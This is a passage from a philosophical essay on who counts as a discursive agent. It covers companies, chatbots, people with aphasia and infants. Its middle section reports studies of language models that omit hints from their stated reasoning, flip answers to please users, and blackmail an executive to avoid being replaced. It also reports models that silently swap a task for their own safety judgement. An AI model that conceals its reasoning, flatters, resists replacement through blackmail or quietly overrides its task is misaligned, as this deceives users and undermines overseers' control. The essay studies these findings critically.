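This refutes Quinton's version, but it doesn't show that the company has a mind. The average family may have 1.7 children, which no actual family has, and nobody concludes that there is an extra family. Pettit also needs to show that the company acts on its judgement, which the average family doesn't do. The company buys the device, cites the danger when the insurer asks, and reconsiders if the device fails a test. He also denies that this is mysterious, since a company whose members had exactly the same judgements and followed the same procedures would reach the same conclusions.

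A sceptic can reply that the members' private aims often explain a company's actions better than its official reasoning does. Voting on the premises gives Alma a motive to misstate her views. She thinks the danger is serious, but if she votes that it is slight, the premise that it is serious fails two to one and she keeps her pay rise. The minutes will then record that the company considers the danger slight, though two of its three members think it is serious. To predict this vote, the inspector would have to know what Alma wanted, and the company's earlier judgements would be little help.

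The sceptic is right that a company's stated reasons may be a poor guide to why it acted. The same was true of the shoppers and their stockings, where it mattered more whether someone could challenge the reason. If the inspector produces accident figures that show the danger is serious, the company can't answer that Alma never meant her vote. It has to dispute the figures, find another reason or buy the device. Whoever speaks for it next year will be in the same position, even if she wasn't there for the vote.

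Human beings still do all the understanding. Somebody has to read the inspector's figures and see that they count against what the company said. Pettit himself calls groups persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". He says they have no perception, memory or feeling of their own, and hold views only on matters that bear on their purpose. Companies therefore give some support to the idea that a discursive agent need not be conscious. But every company consists of conscious people who can already exchange reasons, so companies don't show that an agent could be discursive if none of its members were.

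### When a company argues only to get its way

Companies rarely exchange reasons to find out what is true. A supplier that blames a price rise on the cost of steel may want the highest price the customer will accept, and if the customer proves that steel has become cheaper, the supplier may cite wages instead. On this view, companies give reasons as moves in a negotiation, and Habermas would call their speech strategic.

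Pettit openly sets deception and manipulation aside "for the sake of simplicity". He can fairly say that a selfish motive for joining a practice doesn't make the practice a sham. In his account, people also make promises partly because others will then cooperate with them. A company that explains its prices only to keep its customers may still have to lower those prices when its explanation turns out to be false.

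The omission weakens his claim that groups come under great pressure to be consistent, because that pressure depends on somebody noticing the inconsistency. A company could tell investors that a factory is highly profitable and tell the trade union that it can't afford a pay rise, and it would face no pressure unless the investors and the union compared what they had been told. Pettit allows that a group may sometimes be inconsistent, even covertly, but doubts that it could routinely be so and remain effective. This is more convincing for a party that has to face the same voters every few years than for a company whose customers never meet. The credit agency kept refusing to explain CK's score through several years of litigation.

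Another of Pettit's examples can be used against him. To explain why holding people responsible differs from training a dog, he describes a cartoon in which a boss tells an employee, "They tell me, Jones, that you respond well to intimidation." This is funny because people tend to resent and resist conditioning when they can see it. Pettit concludes that we have to influence a conversable agent by openly giving it reasons. But regulators publish their fines in advance, and companies calmly include them in their budgets. If open conditioning works on companies, perhaps they are more like the dog than like Jones. The evidence isn't conclusive, since most drivers also accept parking fines without feeling insulted, even though they can discuss where they ought to park.

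Whether an exchange with a company is argument or bargaining depends on what makes the company change its position. Suppose a food company has promised to use only free-range eggs and then signs a contract for eggs from caged hens. A customer who spends five pounds a month writes to the company and quotes the promise. A supermarket chain threatens to stop stocking the company's cakes unless it switches to brown eggs, which the chain wrongly believes are healthier. The supermarket has a worse argument than the customer but far more power. If the company cancels the contract because of the customer's letter and tells the supermarket that brown eggs are no healthier, it is responding to reasons. If it ignores the customer and switches to brown eggs, it is responding to the threat.

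Most companies probably do some of each, depending on who is asking and what is at stake. A company that gave way only to threats would be the kind of agent that talks constantly in terms of reasons but responds only to incentives. The customer could still rely on its promises if a court would enforce them, but trying to persuade it would waste her time.

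## Language models that produce reasons on request

Human beings do all the understanding in a company, but the company can now leave its correspondence to a language model, a program that developers train to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, and then to give useful answers. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot built on such a model whether she can plant out her tomatoes in early April. It tells her to wait until late May because frost would kill them. When she asks how it knows, it gives the usual date of the last frost in her area. When she mentions that she has a heated greenhouse, it withdraws the advice and explains why the greenhouse matters.

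A transcript of this exchange would look much like Ann and Ben's conversation about the red cloth. If exchanging reasons requires only performance, the chatbot seems to be doing it. But it may also require standing, meaning that others can hold the speaker to what it says, and a transcript can't show whether the chatbot has standing.

### Whether playing the game is enough

Brandom's theory has led philosophers to opposite conclusions about chatbots. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system has a place in the space of reasons as long as it can take part in exchanging them. He thinks the extreme complexity of such systems' networks doesn't prevent them from being rational agents. That seems right, since nobody could trace what went on in Ann's brain in the fabric shop either. But in Brandom's game, a player who makes a claim takes on a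 commitment, so someone who thinks a chatbot can't take on commitments will deny that it is taking part, however good its sentences are.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that it can't:

1. To assert something is to act, and the speaker becomes responsible for justifying what she has said.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So a machine can't assert anything, and its output isn't testimony.

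For the second step, Sparrow and Flenady rely on a near-consensus among writers on the ethics of AI. They also offer their own explanation, drawing on Wittgenstein. To hold someone responsible, they argue, we must be able to tell whether that person feels remorse or only irritation at the consequences, and we tell this from the person's face and tone of voice. On this view, it is unclear what it would mean to say that something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. Sparrow and Flenady accept that many philosophers will reject this explanation. The rest of their argument requires only that machines are not moral agents, whatever the reason.

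Sparrow and Flenady think the chatbot is like Brandom's parrot, and if Nadia relies on its frost dates, she can't blame it when the plants die. Its output can justify a belief only if a person vouches for it. They argue that people overlook this "testimony gap" because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before they use it. The person who vouches need not know how the machine works. It may be enough that she has seen it perform reliably and that her peers trust her judgement. But if someone challenges a particular output, she can't justify it by saying that the machine produced it.

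The argument seems to require more responsibility of a speaker than assertion does. The six-year-old who argues about bedtime makes assertions, and his parents hold him to them when they point out that he said he was tired an hour ago. They can do this without treating him as fully responsible for his actions. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that he is at least learning to be embarrassed when someone catches him in a contradiction, and that a chatbot isn't. But then a chatbot would need only what the boy has in order to make assertions, and he has less than full moral agency.

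The gap also matters more for some outputs than others. Nadia has to trust the chatbot's frost date or look it up, but if it gives her a proof that there is no largest prime number, she can check each line, and the proof supports its conclusion no matter what produced it. Sparrow and Flenady can say that Nadia takes responsibility for the proof by checking it, but the machine has still supplied a good argument that nobody had vouched for beforehand.

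Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, takes a position between these two, arguing that conversation is more like chess than like the weather. A computer can really play chess, just as it can really multiply two numbers, but a simulated storm produces no rain. When a researcher puts a hypothesis to a language model, it may raise an objection, and if she challenges the objection, it may reformulate its argument. A book could also change her mind, but its text would stay the same when she questioned it.

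Denis concludes that a conversation between a person and a language model is real, although only the person is responsible for what she says. Each contribution shapes the next, which he calls interactional reciprocity. This doesn't establish normative reciprocity, in which each party is responsible for its own claims. A model can write a promise without taking on a moral commitment, or an apology without feeling remorse.

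The comparison with chess doesn't settle the dispute, because the dispute is about whether assertion is like chess, where the rules determine what counts as a move no matter who or what makes it. But Denis is right to separate the two kinds of reciprocity, since an agent might be discursive even if nobody could properly blame it.

### Four tests for Nadia's chatbot

If frost is really the chatbot's reason, the chatbot should draw the right conclusions from it. It should give the same advice about courgettes, which frost also kills, and different advice about broad beans, which can survive it. It should change its answer when Nadia mentions the greenhouse, but not when she only asks whether it is sure. If she lets it order the plants, it should have them delivered in late May. And if its advice is wrong and the plants die, the mistake should have some bad consequence for the chatbot. Experiments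 can help test all of these except the last, for which people first have to agree on what would count as a bad consequence for a chatbot.

### A hint that goes unmentioned

Language models can draw at least some of the right consequences of a claim. Even Sparrow and Flenady grant that ChatGPT can sometimes report that a red thing is coloured and can't also be green. It is harder to find out whether a model reaches its answer by the steps it gives. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the written steps don't help produce the answer, an objection to one of them may not affect the answer.

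Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by changing one of them. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a woman has five apples and buys three more, but the researchers alter the model's working so that she buys seven and has twelve. The model may continue with twelve, which shows that it uses the written step but hasn't checked it against the question. It may identify the error and correct the total to eight. Or it may answer eight without comment, in which case the correct answer didn't depend on the step about buying apples. The paper's title indicates that how much the steps matter depends on the difficulty of the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, likewise reports that written reasoning has more influence on harder problems and in models trained specifically to reason.

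Another way is to add a hint to the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

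Young repeated the test on 12 models published for anyone to run, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. Among hints that influenced a model's answer, the share acknowledged in its reasoning ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this share better than its size did. A low rate is therefore avoidable in language models. But the models acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of the hints that encouraged agreement with somebody, one of the lowest rates for any kind of hint.

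These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for hints of the agreeable kind, some of the classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40 and 90 per cent is too large for the choice of classifier to explain.

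Nadia would normally read only the chatbot's final answer. When Young searched for words connected with the hints, he found them in about 87.5 per cent of the models' written reasoning but only about 28.6 per cent of their answers. He suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then leave it out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, is more cautious and notes that an explanation can contain such words without being accurate. A model might mention the professor only to say that he is wrong. Answers are also usually shorter than the reasoning behind them, so they are less likely to contain any particular word.

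People aren't obviously better at this, since nobody who chose the stockings on the right mentioned the stockings' position. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* draws the same comparison. It describes how Anthropic researchers traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model had sometimes made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The paper calls this confabulation and concludes that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning. That conclusion is too strong if, as the paper also reports, the written steps influence the answer on harder problems.

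A reason can be good even if it didn't cause the chatbot's answer, and Nadia can check it by looking up frost dates. But she may not be able to correct the answer by refuting the reason. Suppose she had mentioned that her neighbour, a retired botanist, always plants in April, and the chatbot had agreed with him but cited the mild local climate. If mentioning the neighbour changed the answer, she could prove that the climate is harsh and still get the same advice.

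### "Are you sure?"

An agent that responds to reasons should be able to resist an objection that gives none. Philippe Laban and colleagues tested this in *Are You Sure?* (2023) by asking ten language models questions with known answers, then challenging the models' replies without offering any argument. The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 per cent.

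In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous, Jacob Goldberg and colleagues asked three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. Some objections only said that the answer was wrong, while others added an argument or cited a source. The models changed their answers to agree with the objection in 58 per cent of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 per cent of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent.

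So the 58 per cent doesn't measure how often the models gave way to pressure alone. Bare objections were the most likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one, perhaps because they prompted the model to look again. Objections that cited a source were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model that gives way to an impressive citation is gullible, but its mistake is closer to trusting bad evidence than to simply agreeing with the user.

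Models can also stick to their first answers too much. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview questions with two possible answers, then showed them advice that supposedly came from another model. The researchers sometimes showed a model its own first answer and sometimes hid it, which would be impossible with people because they remember what they have said. When models could see their first answer, they were more confident in it and less likely to change it. But they also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that agreed with it, and the difference was larger than the evidence justified.

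When a model changes its answer, its stated reasons may not change with it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which the same model gave opposite answers under different conditions. Under one condition, Claude partly accepted a misleading suggestion that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician, and under another it rejected the suggestion. The written reasoning for opposite answers was 96 per cent as similar as the reasoning for matching ones. GPT-4o was the exception, citing specific facts when it committed to an answer and admitting that it had no specific knowledge when it didn't. Similar wording is only a rough guide to similar reasoning, though, since two arguments can share nearly every sentence and still differ in the one that determines the conclusion.

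In a small test based on Brandom's theory, Mohiz Muhammad told a model to assume an empirical finding that clashed with one of its premises, to see what it would do with a claim it could no longer defend. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't clearly take back what it had said. People who do this in an argument are often trying to save face, but the model's response may only reflect the many texts in which people do the same.

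None of this shows that language models ignore reasons, and Nadia's chatbot may well have responded to the point about the greenhouse. But if it would also have changed its advice had she only sounded doubtful, the greenhouse may not have been the reason. Training is probably part of the cause, because developers reward models for answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with. Young cites earlier work in which five leading assistants, all trained this way, consistently shifted towards answers the user had suggested.

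### Doing what the reason requires

Sparrow and Flenady borrow Brandom's example of a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire. She doesn't pick up her favourite toy and leave, so she doesn't know what she has said. They make a similar point about ChatGPT, which can connect "red" with "coloured" but can't stop when a traffic light turns red.

This was a fair description of a program that only produced text. Developers now also connect language models to tools that let them send emails, buy things and run other programs, so people can compare what a model says with what it does. But on Habermas's account, speakers show that they are sincere by acting consistently with the attitudes they claim to have. Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that models have no such attitudes, so there is nothing for their actions to be consistent with.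 Nadia can still check whether the tomatoes are due in April or May without settling whether the model has attitudes.

Ruoxi Xu and colleagues compared models' words with their choices in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025). They wrote pairs of questions, one asking for an opinion or value and the other asking what to do in a situation where it would matter. In many models, the two answers often did not match. Training models on only one kind of question had a weak and unpredictable effect on their answers to the other kind, which suggests that getting a model to profess a principle does not reliably make it act on that principle. However, the study tested action only through answers about imaginary situations.

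Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) came closer to real conduct. The researchers put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with another system, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, but this reason did not stop them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

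A model may also depart from what it was asked to do without saying so. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied this in tasks that required models to be faithful to a source, and sorted more than 800 chains of thought from each of three models. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3 per cent in the most faithful category. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning typically discussed the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the task. Claude Sonnet typically judged whether the material was safe instead of doing the task. Its reasoning looked responsible, and only someone who had seen the original instruction could tell that the task had changed. A person who objected to a task on safety grounds would normally be expected to tell whoever had set it, who could then reply.

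Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, distinguishes conforming to a norm from being committed to it. He cites the philosopher Raphaël Millière's criticism that current training produces only "shallow alignment", teaching models to refuse certain requests and repeat certain phrases but not to work out what to do when norms such as honesty and harmlessness conflict. People can therefore get round the training by writing prompts that set one norm against another. This would help explain why a model can state a principle fluently and then fail to follow it in an unfamiliar situation. Fleig-Goldstein points out that people also fail to follow their principles. He thinks what matters is whether an agent can come to see the failure as an error and respond to it.

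### Could a chatbot have something to lose?

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and those who deal with it must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, and that a model further trained for correctness may meet it but still can't be sanctioned. The linguist David Schlangen (2025) similarly says in a lecture that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences, though these may be as mild as somebody's annoyance.

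Nadia's distrust of her chatbot is a sanction only if the chatbot can connect it with the mistake and has some reason to mind. She can already be annoyed with the chatbot, stop believing it and tell her friends not to use it, but she could do the same with a faulty thermometer, and that would just be a sensible way to treat a broken tool.

Memory would be a start. If the chatbot kept a record of past conversations, Nadia could point out next spring if its new advice contradicts what it told her this year. Developers can store the conversations and feed them back in, and Kumaran's experiment suggests that a model treats an answer differently when its input shows that the answer was its own. Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, includes a "traceable biography" among four criteria for judging what he calls artificial discursive agents.

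But a record isn't enough, since a diary may contain every promise its owner has made and nobody blames the diary when she breaks them. Developers also replace their models, often under the same name, so next spring Nadia may be quoting one model's words to another. The new model could still take on the old one's commitments, as a company's new managers inherit their predecessors' promises. To do so, it would have to treat the old model's advice as its own and either defend it or take it back.

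Training already works something like a sanction. When people rate an answer badly, developers can adjust the model to make similar answers less likely. *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* argues that models can learn to follow rules of inference only to the extent that people hold them accountable for what they produce. On this view, accountability is part of how a speaker learns to reason, not a status it acquires afterwards. Parents do something similar when they ask a toddler how she knows, before she can really answer. But the adjustment changes the model whether or not it could recognise what was wrong with the answer, which makes it more like training a dog than criticising a colleague. And if people give bad ratings to answers they merely dislike, training teaches the model to yield to their preferences.

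Fleig-Goldstein thinks an AI system could be accountable if its commitments were strong enough, and he proposes a way to detect commitments without looking for beliefs inside the machine. An agent shows commitment to a goal through what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to change how it thinks so that it keeps doing as well as possible when its own limits change. A tired bookkeeper who starts checking every sum twice shows that she is committed to getting the accounts right. Similarly, a chatbot committed to accurate advice might start looking up frost dates if it could no longer rely on its memory. The tighter the limits under which an agent can still adapt in this way, the stronger its commitment.

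This proposal has the advantage of being testable, but it may be too easy to satisfy. A chess program that changes how it searches when it runs short of memory also seems to be doing its best within its limits, and few people would blame it for losing. The capacity also concerns how an agent pursues a goal, and it isn't obvious why an agent that has it would owe anyone an answer. Fleig-Goldstein's remarks about driving suggest a possible connection. A driver who pleads incompetence may escape a speeding fine but lose her licence, so she has a reason to accept responsibility. Nadia could likewise take away the chatbot's permission to order plants. That would matter to a system that had its own goals for the garden, but hardly at all to one that only answers questions.

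The remaining possibility is that an owner bears the cost. In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare later. Air Canada's rules didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt.

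Butlin and Viebahn would call the chatbot's message a proxy assertion if it was made on the airline's behalf. The commitment was the airline's and not the chatbot's. Moffatt could complain to the airline, and the error cost it money. Sparrow and Flenady also worry about holding people responsible for output they had no way of checking. This worry is minor for an airline, which knows its own fares and chose to use a chatbot, but it would be serious for a nurse whose hospital made her sign a model's diagnoses.

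A chatbot's owner could also promise to honour whatever the chatbot concedes in an argument. If an airline did this, the chatbot would do the reasoning and the airline would pay for its concessions, so a customer with a good objection could deal with the two much as he would with a company and its spokesman. An airline would be unwise to promise this while some customers could get a refund just by asking the chatbot whether it was sure.

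## People without speech, and other places to draw the line

A chatbot may write a fluent argument that played no part in producing its answer. Conversely, people who have lost most of their language to a stroke or an infection often seem to have good reasons for what they think but can't say or write them. Their cases bear on Davidson's view that only creatures with language have beliefs, and on how far people can give and take reasons without sentences.

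### Arithmetic without grammar

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties, S.A., S.O. and P.R., whose aphasia had largely destroyed their grammar. The men heard or read sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man. Guessing would get about 50 out of 100 right, and the men scored between 32 and 49. They still understood many single words, but they couldn't use word order to tell who had killed whom.

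Order matters in arithmetic too, since 59 − 13 is not 13 − 59. On 40 subtractions of this kind, the men scored 40, 35 and 37. Varley and colleagues also gave them 64 problems in which the brackets changed the answer. For example, 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but ignoring the brackets and working from left to right gives 24. The men solved 45, 52 and 43 of these, and made only seven left-to-right mistakes between them. When S.O. had to write ever larger numbers below 3, he began with 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995 and eventually reached 2.99999.

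S.O. had been a university professor with advanced skills in mathematics, but he did worse than the other two at multiplication and division, so his training doesn't explain the results. The men also don't seem to have calculated in number words. S.A. and S.O. often made mistakes with spoken or written number words, though they made none with digits in tests with numbers up to 20. If they had translated the problems into words, they should have made many more calculation mistakes.

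### Causes, beliefs and hidden rules

*Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes tests that Varley had already given S.A., a retired police officer, on causes and on other people's beliefs. In one, S.A. saw a picture of a car crashed into a tree and had to point to the likely cause, choosing from an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. He did well at this, and he reached the 84th percentile on a standard intelligence test in which people arrange pictures to tell a story.

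To prepare for the tests about beliefs, S.A. guessed how many balls were in a bag while the experimenter showed him a card with a thought bubble and the word "think". He then counted the balls while the experimenter showed him a card with the word "really". Once he had grasped the difference, he saw containers with unexpected contents, such as a pillbox full of buttons, and had to indicate what somebody else would think was inside. He made some mistakes but scored well above chance. Another man with severe aphasia, M.R., answered all five questions of this kind correctly.

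A third patient, P.H., is especially relevant to the theory that children learn to think about beliefs by learning sentences like "Sally thinks that the ball is in the box". According to *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar*, P.H. had trouble with this construction but performed almost perfectly on tests about false beliefs, including a test without words about what one person believes about another person's belief.

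The most recent study, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026), tested S.A., by then 78, and a 50-year-old man called G.S. The men saw a list of numbers turn into another list and had to work out the rule, such as "reverse the numbers". S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as well as people without aphasia did. On a test with geometric patterns they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, far above the average for their ages.

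Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of healthy adults. The language areas responded slightly more when people had to discover a rule than when they only had to apply one, but showed no reliable difference between hard and easy syllogisms. Even a stronger response would not have proved that reasoning needs these areas. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes a task about pictured events that engages the language areas in healthy people but does not require them.

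Adams objects that the patients in all these studies may have used what was left of their language to understand the experimenters' explanations of the tasks. Varley told him that the explanations took a lot of gesturing and drawing, which would hardly have been necessary if the patients' language had been working normally. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. In a 1973 experiment that Adams also discusses, people with severe aphasia learned to form three-word sentences such as "Andrea stir water" from paper symbols, with about 80 per cent accuracy. They had clearly kept some ability to use symbols, though apparently not the grammar of English.

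### When aphasia and poor reasoning go together

Larger groups of patients have done less well than S.A. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not, using the same kind of picture-arranging test that S.A. had done well on. Patients with aphasia earned 35 per cent of the points on average, and the others 61 per cent. The two groups did about equally well at matching faces, which requires good eyesight and attention but little reasoning. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps because people talk to themselves as they work.

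This is compatible with what Varley found if language helps with reasoning but is not necessary for it. If the picture test required grammar, S.A. should have failed it. The group averages show that people with aphasia often have trouble reasoning, but not that losing language causes it. Kean and colleagues point out that a stroke can easily damage both the language areas and nearby areas that serve other kinds of thought. Baldo and colleagues allowed for the size of the damage, but two injuries of the same size can affect different areas. Their figures also make it less clear that aphasia affects reasoning in particular. Only 13.5 per cent of the patients with aphasia scored in the seriously impaired range at arranging pictures, compared with 18.9 per cent at spotting what was missing from a picture, which takes less reasoning.

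A similar doubt applies to *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, a study of 14 people with a disease that gradually destroys language. They were worse than healthy people at judging how wordless videos about false beliefs should end, and those who had more trouble with grammar tended to score lower. But their scores also depended on how well they could shift their attention and keep things in mind, so the disease may have affected more than their language.

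In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson draw on the aphasia studies and on brain scans to argue that people don't think in language. They add that some people speak fluently but reason poorly, and that languages seem to suit speakers and listeners. For instance, common words tend to be short, and grammatically linked words tend to be close together in a sentence.

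This conclusion counts against Davidson, but not against everyone who thinks discursivity is special. Exchanging reasons is a form of communication, so a defender of discursivity can agree that language is for communication. Mercier and Sperber, who hold that people reason mainly to persuade each other and to check what others say, might even welcome the idea.

### Did they first learn to reason in conversation?

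S.A. had been talking for decades before he lost his language, so a follower of Davidson could say that he acquired beliefs through conversation and kept them afterwards. For the same reason, his case would be compatible with Pettit's account of how conversation could have produced judgement and reasoning. Varley and colleagues allow that number words and grammar may help children to learn mathematics, and Kean and colleagues say that their study doesn't address how children learn to reason.

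To settle this, researchers would need evidence from people who have little language yet or who learned it late. Adams cites experiments in which 18-month-old infants watched someone return to a room after an object had been moved. The infants looked longer when she searched in the object's real location than when she searched where she had left it, as if they had expected her to be mistaken. But they may only have learned how people usually behave, without thinking about beliefs.

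Baldo and colleagues describe a woman known as Chelsea, who was born with a hearing loss that went untreated until she got hearing aids at 32. She learned only limited language after that. She did well on several tests of visual and spatial skill, but much worse on tests that required reasoning, including the picture-arranging test. We would expect this result if people need language to learn to reason. But Chelsea is only one person, and a child who can't understand what others say probably also misses much of what they would have taught her.

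Deaf people in Nicaragua began to develop a new sign language in the 1970s. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that adults who had learned an early form of the language had few signs for thinking and knowing, and did worse than younger signers on a false-belief test that used hardly any language. About two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better on the test.

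Even this doesn't show that the exchange of reasons made the difference. The signers had gained vocabulary, but they had also spent two more years talking with others. A better study would follow late learners closely enough to show whether their reasoning improves when they learn words for beliefs or when other people start to challenge what they say. It would also have to test reasoning about things like boxes and food, since chimpanzees can do some of that without having words for beliefs or being challenged to give reasons.

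### Giving a reason with a pencil

People who lose their grammar may still be able to exchange some reasons. The McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language*, an account of Kean's study for the public, mentions that the patients could use gestures or a sketch to convey the rules they had found. Adams also describes a game on a nine-square grid, in which one player knows where both players' tokens should end up and must convey this by moving his own token. A patient called S.T. succeeded 80 per cent of the time when conveying the positions, and 79 per cent when working them out from the other player's moves.

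A sketch of a rule is only a report, but a man like S.A. could probably do more. Suppose his wife works out 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and writes 24. He shakes his head, circles the brackets and writes 6. He has shown her what is wrong with her calculation, and if she points to a mistake in his next one, he can correct it. In a small way, they are exchanging reasons. Nobody has tested the patients on this, and it would be much harder for him to explain with a pencil why she should have forgiven her sister. Discursive agents therefore seem not to need grammatical sentences, but to have far fewer things they can argue about without them.

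### Babies and people who will never argue

An eight-month-old baby hasn't begun to exchange reasons, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. If the ability to exchange reasons is the most basic division among agents, it separates these people from the adults who look after them.

People who can't answer for what they do don't necessarily matter less, because whether others should care what happens to them is a separate question. A nurse owes careful treatment to a patient who can't respond to anything. A baby is better off than an adult in one way, because nobody can fairly blame him for what he does.

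Critics still have some reason to fear that people will treat the division as a ranking, partly because of the word "person". Philosophers use it for those who can answer for themselves, and also for those whom it would be especially wrong to kill. Pettit calls conversable agents persons, so in his sense a political party can be a person while a newborn baby is not yet one. He is defining which agents others can hold to their word, not whose life matters, but readers can easily confuse the two meanings.

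Some philosophers do connect moral standing with mental capacities. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argues that the special wrongness of killing a person depends on capacities that some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack. Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has such disabilities, objects in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) that moral standing should not depend on having the right capacities. She gives much more weight to relationships, such as the one between parent and child. This may seem to leave a child whom nobody loves unprotected, but Kittay can reply that every child is somebody's child, even if the parent is a bad one.

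Drawing conclusions about moral worth from discursivity requires a further premise, such as that we owe something only to those who could argue with us about it. Discourse ethics, which Habermas developed with Karl-Otto Apel, may seem to supply this premise. It holds that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in open discussion, and a baby can't accept or reject anything in a discussion.

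Crelier (2012), in *La ética discursiva y el problema del conocimiento prelingüístico*, tries to extend discourse ethics to those who can't take part in argument. He starts from its claim that anyone who argues has already accepted a duty to treat everyone affected as a person with equal rights, whether or not they join in. He then points out that the duty also applies to people who aren't arguing at the time. We expect someone who commits a serious wrong to be able to justify it, even if she wasn't arguing when she did it. Discourse ethics therefore already concerns what people could say as well as what they do say, so it can include children who can't speak yet and people who no longer can.

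Crelier goes on to include animals whose thinking resembles ours. A chimpanzee shows frustration if a person stops handing it food for no apparent reason, but waits patiently if something prevents the person from handing it over. The chimpanzee can't say that it sees the difference, but we can say so for it. Crelier thinks such knowledge is "virtually" expressible in language, and that the principle of discourse ethics can therefore apply to an animal that has it.

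This works well for infants and for people like S.A., but less well for people with the most severe disabilities. Crelier leaves aside beings whose biology gives them none of the capacities connected with language, and some people seem to have very few of these capacities. The idea that everyone affected counts would be a safer basis for including them. A care home's rules about meals affect a resident who has never understood a word, so those who discuss the rules have to consider her. Someone else must speak for her and may get her wishes wrong. She can't argue with that person, but they can learn something about her wishes by watching whether she eats.

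### Feeling, caring and planning

Jeremy Bentham asked whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Many people would likewise divide agents by sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. They argue that nothing can matter to an agent that feels nothing, however cleverly it pursues its goals. Sentience gives the better answer about the resident in the care home, since her meals matter to her whether or not she could ever discuss them. It does worse with the company that voted on a safety device. The company feels no more than the robot on the table does, so sentience groups the two together, even though only the company can reply to an inspector's letter.

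Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), looks instead at how agents relate to their own desires. He describes two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to stay clean to win, but it usually loses. The other also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins. Frankfurt calls the second a wanton and says that only the first is a person. A wanton may reason well about how to get the drug, and might even discuss its dangers intelligently, so Frankfurt's division captures a difference that discursivity could miss. The division is less useful for deciding whom to argue with. For example, a woman might care deeply about being generous but refuse to listen when her friends tell her that her enormous presents embarrass them. She is a person by Frankfurt's standard, but her friends might have more success arguing with a wanton who was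 willing to listen.

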